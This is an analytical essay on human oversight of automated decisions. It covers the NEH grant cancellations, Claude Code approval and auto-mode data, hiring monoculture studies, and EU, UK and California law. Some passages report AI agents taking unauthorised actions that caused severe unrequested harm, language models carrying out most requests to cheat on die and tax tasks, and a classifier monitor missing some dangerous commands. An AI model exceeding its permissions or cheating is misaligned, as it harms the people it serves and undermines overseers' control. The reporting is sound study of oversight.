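In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars and cultural organisations, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Grant recipients and scholarly associations sued, and the court's 143-page decision gives a clearer account of who made the decisions than the VA has given of its own.

According to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, officials affiliated with DOGE ordered a review of Biden-era grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". The court found that the officials relied heavily on ChatGPT to generate "DEI rationales" from cursory information about the grants, and that the officials had "decisive authority" over which grants to end. *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (Katersky and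 Charalambous, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that this process did not "conform to, or even resemble" the agency's usual review.

Such a rationale is weak evidence about a grant because a model can write a plausible sentence linking almost any history project to race or gender. The officials who read the rationales also had little reason to question them, because they were looking for grants to cancel.

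On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful. According to Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*, they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and had no basis in statute. The free-speech violation was discrimination against particular viewpoints. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, says the ruling reinstated every grant.

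The use of a language model was not one of the three grounds for the ruling. The officials would probably have lost even if they had picked the same grants without a model, for the same reasons and with the same lack of authority. The ruling comes from a trial court, so it does not bind judges in other cases.

### Who decides in a coding session

The largest records of agents at work come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Outsiders can't check these records against the original sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

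On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts. After each one, Claude took around ten actions and wrote an average of 2,400 words. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take 40 minutes per session.

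The 70% figure is based on who stated a decision, so it may overstate how much users came up with themselves. Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts showed that people can adopt an agent's choice and still regard the result as their own. If a user types "compare the groups over time", that can look like a human decision in the transcript even if the agent had just recommended it.

Users who knew the subject did better, especially when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts achieved success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices, after adjusting for the kind of work. But models rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a user who gives precise feedback may look more expert while also leaving clearer evidence of success. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards,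 and it excluded sessions that ran without a person.

### Approvals and interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people supervise Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

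These two trends are compatible because a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while a user who lets it run has to interrupt it. Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to their preference. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

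Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by August, users were approving 97% of individual permission requests but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't establish this. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99.9%. Better evidence comes from a company experiment in which paid testers blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

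Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog article on Anthropic's figures, reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. It also describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviewers may have grown careless, or they may have learned which tasks the agents did well and had less to correct.

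On 14 August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode a separate model, called a classifier, decides whether each of Claude's actions may go ahead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), when the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude returns to manual approval if it can't make progress. Anthropic still advises people to review high-risk changes themselves, such as changes to systems already in use.

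The company supported the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Most organisational records lack this kind of comparison, but the users had chosen their own settings. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the figures would make manual approval look worse than it is. AI developers also disclosed during 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions.

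### Staff attention at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic described how its own employees work with agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the company as saying that its agents' combined working hours first exceeded human working hours in March. By August, the interactive agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but check agents would have ten minutes to review each hour of agent work.

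Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls human attention the new "bottleneck". Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer compared the work to looking after several children who all want attention at once.

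Time in meetings at Anthropic rose by 20% in a year. The company attributes this to a need for groups to check decisions that one person used to make alone. Hiring may explain part of the increase, since the company now has more than 3,500 employees and has added many non-technical staff. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage others.

The waiting time is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks. An agent left open over lunch is waiting for a person, but an idle agent costs little, and the delay may not hold up anything important. The reading load is stronger evidence, though press accounts disagree about its size. Infobae reports that even non-technical employees would need more than half a working day per week to read everything their agents produce, while Inc. Russia reports that they would need half of their working time. Staff could manage the lower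 figure, but at the higher one most would have to leave much of the output unread.

Anthropic says it has seen no sign that the quality of its code is falling, but acknowledges that more code does not mean better code. Problems could take time to appear. Inc. Russia cites a Drexel University professor who warns that when a system works well for months, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result. When it fails, their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility.

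### Where projects send Jev's doubtful cases

Anthropic's logs describe one company's products. In *Jev in the Wild*, Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) examined many developers' use of Jev, the typed decision model, across 2,170 public projects. They collected the projects from the code-sharing site GitHub on 22 September 2026, a week after Jev's release, and had an AI agent check and label each one. In 77% of the projects Jev judged whether something had a certain property, and in 31% it selected actions.

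The survey traces the code of several projects that pass doubtful cases to a person, and these examples differ widely. It does not count how many projects do this.

| Project | What Jev decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Jev Review | Which code changes look risky | A person makes the final assessment |
| pi-jev | Whether an agent's action looks dangerous | By default, the user gets a warning and the action can still run |
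| tax-doc-classifier | Which tax form a page belongs to | The program can set low-confidence pages aside |
| jev-router | Which language model should handle a request | If confidence is too low, the current model stays in use |

A count of projects that involve a person could be misleading. In the pi-jev project, for example, the user sees a warning, but the action goes ahead without waiting for an answer unless the user has switched on a stricter mode, so there is a human in the loop only in that mode.

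Only two of the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed described sending low-confidence cases to a person, and one of the two did not test that step. Many did not report where such cases went. Public code and early papers may underrepresent banks and hospitals, which keep their systems private and have more reason to involve staff. Many of the projects are also games or experiments in which a person would have nothing useful to add.

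### Review when decisions outnumber reviewers

The VA would have had to review more than 2,500 contracts a day to get through 76,000 in 30 days. Lavingia said nobody could do this by hand. A typical Claude Code session involves about 40 actions, and one user may have several sessions open. In both cases, a model took over the first check and people saw only a selection of the contracts or actions.

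The two systems show people different decisions, so people can catch different mistakes. VA employees received the contracts that the model had marked for cancellation, so they had a chance to catch a wrong cancellation before it did any harm. In auto mode, users are mainly told about the commands that the classifier has blocked, and a dangerous command that it misses runs without anyone seeing it. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so it would let through about 110 out of 1,000, compared with about 864 for the human testers. Auto mode is much safer on these figures, but a person is unlikely to catch those 110 in time.

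Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones. This is a reason to ask them to approve the plan and leave approval of routine commands to software. It doesn't show that they reject the right plans, since a user may turn down a sound plan because she wanted something else. A harmless plan can also require a harmful command, so irreversible commands need a separate check.

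Even a count of the flagged contracts that the VA kept after review would help outsiders judge how well the reviewers checked the list. If they kept 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged contracts, they were correcting a bad list, but if they kept 20, they were probably approving it.

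## Arguments and laws on requiring a human decision

When an organisation has more decisions than its reviewers can properly examine, it can hire more people, let software decide alone, or have staff approve cases they have barely read. Several legislatures have restricted decisions made by software alone. People support these laws for different reasons, and a safeguard that addresses one reason may not address another.

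### Someone has to answer for the decision

According to a page attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual, a computer "can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision". The argument assumes that someone must answer for every important decision by explaining it, compensating anyone it wrongly harmed, and facing penalties that encourage care. A computer can't do any of these things in a way that matters to the victim.

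The conclusion also depends on the premise that only whoever makes a decision can answer for it, but the law often holds someone else responsible. An employer generally pays for harm its staff cause at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. A legislature could make a bank liable for its model's decisions in the same way. That might encourage more care than requiring a loan officer to sign off on them, because the bank chooses the model and can pay to test it, and the officer usually can't do either.

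Defenders of human decisions can answer that a large company spreads blame so widely that nobody feels it, whereas an officer who could lose her job has a personal reason to refuse a bad recommendation. But she can refuse only if she has the time, information and authority to do so. The accountability argument therefore supports making the organisation liable or giving a person real control over the decision, but not requiring a signature from someone without that control.

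### Reasons, and a chance to dispute them

A person refused a loan may know something the lender doesn't, but she needs to know the reason for the refusal to dispute it. If the bank says it refused her because of an unpaid debt, she can show that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Many people also think public bodies owe citizens an explanation as a matter of respect, even when the explanation changes nothing.

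The best reply is that a lender can give reasons and let applicants dispute them without having a human make the initial decision. It can rerun its model with a smaller loan or a higher income and tell the applicant what would have changed the answer. This is more reliable than asking the model to explain itself. Human explanations have faults too, as shown by the analysts who rarely credited their AI agent. Most applicants would still want a person who can listen to the dispute and overrule the model, which is an argument for a human appeal.

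### Unusual cases and plain mistakes

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a dilemma for judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals. They have to treat everyone alike by following rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances. For example, a welfare office might cut payments to anyone who misses two appointments. If a claimant missed hers because she was giving birth, an official can see that the rule wasn't meant for her situation.

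Older software would have cut the payment unless its designers had included a field for childbirth. A language model can read the claimant's letter and make an exception, so the argument from unusual cases is weaker against language models than against the fixed scoring systems that Green mostly discusses. But a model still depends on the information in the file, and it won't phone a claimant to ask what happened unless someone has built it to. If it is told to ignore excuses, it will probably ignore them in every case, while some officials would complain until their managers changed the rule.

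Another argument for requiring a human decision is that models make errors, and a person who checks each decision can catch them. This works only if reviewers prevent more harm than they cause, and in experiments many reviewers defer to wrong advice. Some reviewers do improve on the model, usually those who know the subject well, but a law requiring review can't give reviewers the ability to recognize errors.

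### When every employer uses the same model

When employers share a model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be rejected by all of them, as in the example of the ten recruiters. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that sharing a model can also hurt the employers, even when the model is more accurate than any of their recruiters.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool, which contains one outstanding applicant. Each firm's recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, and the model ranks her first 70% of the time. Otherwise, they rank her last. The recruiters err independently, but the model gives both firms the same ranking.

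| What the firms use | Chance that a given firm hires her | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at both | 37.5% | 75% |
| Model at one, recruiter at the other | 52.5% with the model, 32.5% with the recruiter | 85% |
| The same model at both | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the model whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They are then less likely to hire the candidate than if both had kept their recruiters, because both firms miss her whenever the model does. If the model were right 80% of the time, the loss would disappear, since her chance of being hired would be 80%, against 75% with the recruiters. The danger is therefore greatest when a model is only somewhat better than people.

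Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that competition among good models won't remove the problem.

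Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 employers had picked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a model drawn at random, about 20% got no interview. That 20% includes some applicants whom every employer was right to reject because their résumés were a poor match for the job.

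Exclusion from interviews doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who find work. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues gave each employer one vacancy and let each applicant take one job. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because those it ranked highest received several offers and could choose. Applicants it ranked low had less chance of finding a job by sending more applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made getting a job about seven times as likely when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model.

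Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. If a coin flip decided each model's preference, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The pre-trained versions of the models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained versions, the kind that employers would use, excluded 17.3%.

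Most of that increase came from growing agreement about skills and experience, which is what an employer wants from a better model. More troubling, among candidates with the same qualifications, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of those whose graduation dates put them at 45 or over, compared with 14.5% of those at 35 or under. The models were given short lists of traits rather than full résumés, and all ten were small enough to run on a single chip, so the figures may differ for the systems employers buy.

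Human approval of each rejection would solve this problem only if the reviewers judged independently, because reviewers who defer to a shared model repeat its pattern of rejections. An employer could add variety more cheaply by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants the model rejected. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators run the same audit on many firms, since no single firm can see that its rejections match those of other firms.

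### Cheating through a machine

The arguments so far are about protecting the person being judged. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the person delegating the task. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for every point reported, so reporting ten sixes paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it for them.

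| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people profit from false reports without explicitly asking for them. A manager who tells an agent to cut the cost of insurance claims could likewise benefit from unlawful refusals that she never requested and would have been ashamed to put in writing.

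In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. In the die task, they asked humans and models to cheat about equally often. But across that task and one about tax evasion, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. Three of the four models still cheated most of the time in the die task after a general reminder about honesty. A flat ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, but only when the researchers added it to the end of the user's message.

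This is a good argument for keeping people in a chain of command, because a clerk can refuse to backdate a form. The sums were tiny, though, and these models are several generations old, so current ones may refuse more often. But the result with the dial doesn't depend on the model's quality, because the program behind it was trivial. Requiring managers to state the rules they want applied may also reduce cheating without anyone having to approve individual cases, since participants who had to state rules cheated far less than those with the dial.

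### The case against a general requirement

If an agency receives 50,000 claims a year and human review takes ten minutes per claim, the reviews take about 8,300 hours, or full-time work for four or five people. Claimants also have to wait, and a family that is behind on the rent may prefer a correct answer today to the same answer after human review in six weeks. If the agency doesn't hire the extra staff, reviewers have only seconds for each claim, and claimants still wait but don't get careful review. Reviewing only refusals would reduce the work, and it would suit benefits and loans better than parole, where a wrong approval can also do serious harm.

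People who can override a model can show mercy in unusual cases, but they can also bring back the bias and noise that the model was meant to remove. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions where judges received a risk score for each defendant. The judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

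Green mainly criticizes the laws themselves. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. In London, for example, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

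He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. If judges can't tell a good score from a bad one, this reasoning does more to keep the scores in use than to protect defendants.

Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping. He mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and cardiologists with AI help made fewer serious errors than those without it. His practical conclusion still holds, because he asks agencies for evidence that their own reviewers can do the job. The child welfare office might be able to supply that evidence, but an agency that couldn't should not cite its reviewers as a safeguard.

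Another objection is that requiring a human decision can be unfair to the reviewers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who were used to automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the design of the automation had helped put them in that position.

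Software sellers can create the same arrangement by telling users to override mistakes. Green notes that the developer of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, acknowledged that it makes mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate. Any error then looks like the fault of whoever failed to override it. Elish's point is a reason not to punish a clerk for missing one error among 400 decisions in a day, though it doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the time and knowledge to catch a mistake and didn't bother. It is also the best argument against the view that naming a responsible human settles the question of accountability.

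### Which safeguard answers which argument

Approval of every case is only one way to involve people, and for several of these arguments it isn't the best one.

| Safeguard | Arguments it answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each case | Mistakes, unusual cases, refusal of improper orders | Fails without time, knowledge and authority |
| A person monitors and can intervene | Errors visible only across many cases, such as social bias | Comes too late for irreversible decisions |
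| A person hears appeals | Reasons and dispute, unusual cases | Helps only those who appeal |
| Testing before use | Unproven systems and unproven reviewers | Goes out of date when the model or prompt changes |
| A ban on machine decisions | Objections that better accuracy would not remove | Gives up the benefit where the machine does better |

Appeals leave most errors uncorrected, even though they seem fair and inexpensive. If a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people, one in ten appeals, and half of the appeals succeed, 950 people still have the wrong answer. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the harm may be done before they get one. Borrowers also don't appeal when they receive loans they should have been refused, so a lender that learns about errors only from appeals will think its model is too strict and never too lenient.

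Green proposes a form of testing before use. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This answers his objection, but it would slow adoption. A supplier may also replace a language model within months, so the agency would need to repeat at least the tests.

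Bans make the most sense where people object to a machine making the decision at all, however accurate it is. Someone may accept that a model predicts reoffending better than a judge and still think that only a person should send another person to prison. A ban can also allow AI a smaller role. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement but allows it to advise.

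None of these safeguards determines who pays when something goes wrong. That requires a liability rule, which a legislature can combine with any of them.

### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For many loans, Article 22 in effect gives applicants a right to appeal an automated decision to a person.

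A company could try to get around the word "solely" by employing someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice closed a different gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision.

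The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the credit agency wouldn't owe her an explanation if it had decided nothing. The same reasoning could cover a company that sells ratings of job applicants, if employers rarely interview anyone with a low rating.

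In February 2025 the court strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

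Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a wider package of amendments, that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its position, so the existing article still applied.

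Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies before anyone makes a decision. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the estate agents whose valuations followed a manipulated price largely denied that it had influenced them.

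Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest to this for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also bans some uses, including predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality traits.

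The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. It adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

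### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now use software alone to make most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

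The Act defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement". This writes into law the regulators' view that token approval does not count as meaningful involvement, though the phrase still needs interpreting and ministers can specify what counts. On the whole, the reform moves Britain from restricting automated decisions, with exceptions, towards permitting them with a right of appeal. It therefore depends heavily on people knowing they can appeal and having the time to do so.

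### California's ban on firing by software alone

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he agreed unregulated automation by employers could harm workers but called the bill "overly broad". He objected that it would have required notices from businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools", and he thought its limits on customer ratings could stop firms from rewarding good staff.

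A narrower version, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026. It covers discipline and dismissal, but not hiring or promotion, and does not protect independent contractors. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews.

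National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If a human reviewer finds in the file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag. The employer must also tell a disciplined or dismissed worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and must say whom to contact. On request, the employer must describe the worker's data that the system used.

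This is a better rule than requiring only a signature because the reviewer has to look at evidence. But someone told to corroborate a result may look harder for facts that support it than for facts that don't. The word "primarily" is also open to dispute, since an employer could say the software was one factor among several and skip both the corroboration and the notice. The labour commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, and they will have to decide how to test such claims.

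Legal commentators disagree about when SB 947 takes effect. The article with the absence example gives 1 January 2027 for both SB 947 and a companion bill. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* gives 1 July 2027 for SB 947 and January for the other bills, and its bill-by-bill dates look more reliable.

### Mobley v. Workday

SB 947 would not help Derek Mobley, who says that software kept him from being hired. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from Workday, a business software company, and was rejected for all of them. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts that he began to suspect a machine when a rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night. The timing is weak evidence by itself, because a company can schedule an email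 to go out hours after a person has made the decision.

Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. Much of his case rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without good reason. The theory suits a case about software because plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

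On 22 June 2026 the judge largely rejected another attempt by Workday to have claims dismissed. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability law can go ahead, while a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that California law shouldn't cover applicants and jobs in other states. According to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she accepted for now the plaintiffs' argument that the scoring and rejections originated in Workday's California operations. She has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

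A Workday spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of the process. SCHUFA's defence was similar, and whether Workday's tools make decisions may also depend on how closely customers follow the output. A tool that only ranks applicants can still exclude someone if recruiters never read past the first page of the list. To show that this happened, the plaintiffs will need records of scores and outcomes from many employers, which a rejected applicant cannot collect without a lawsuit.
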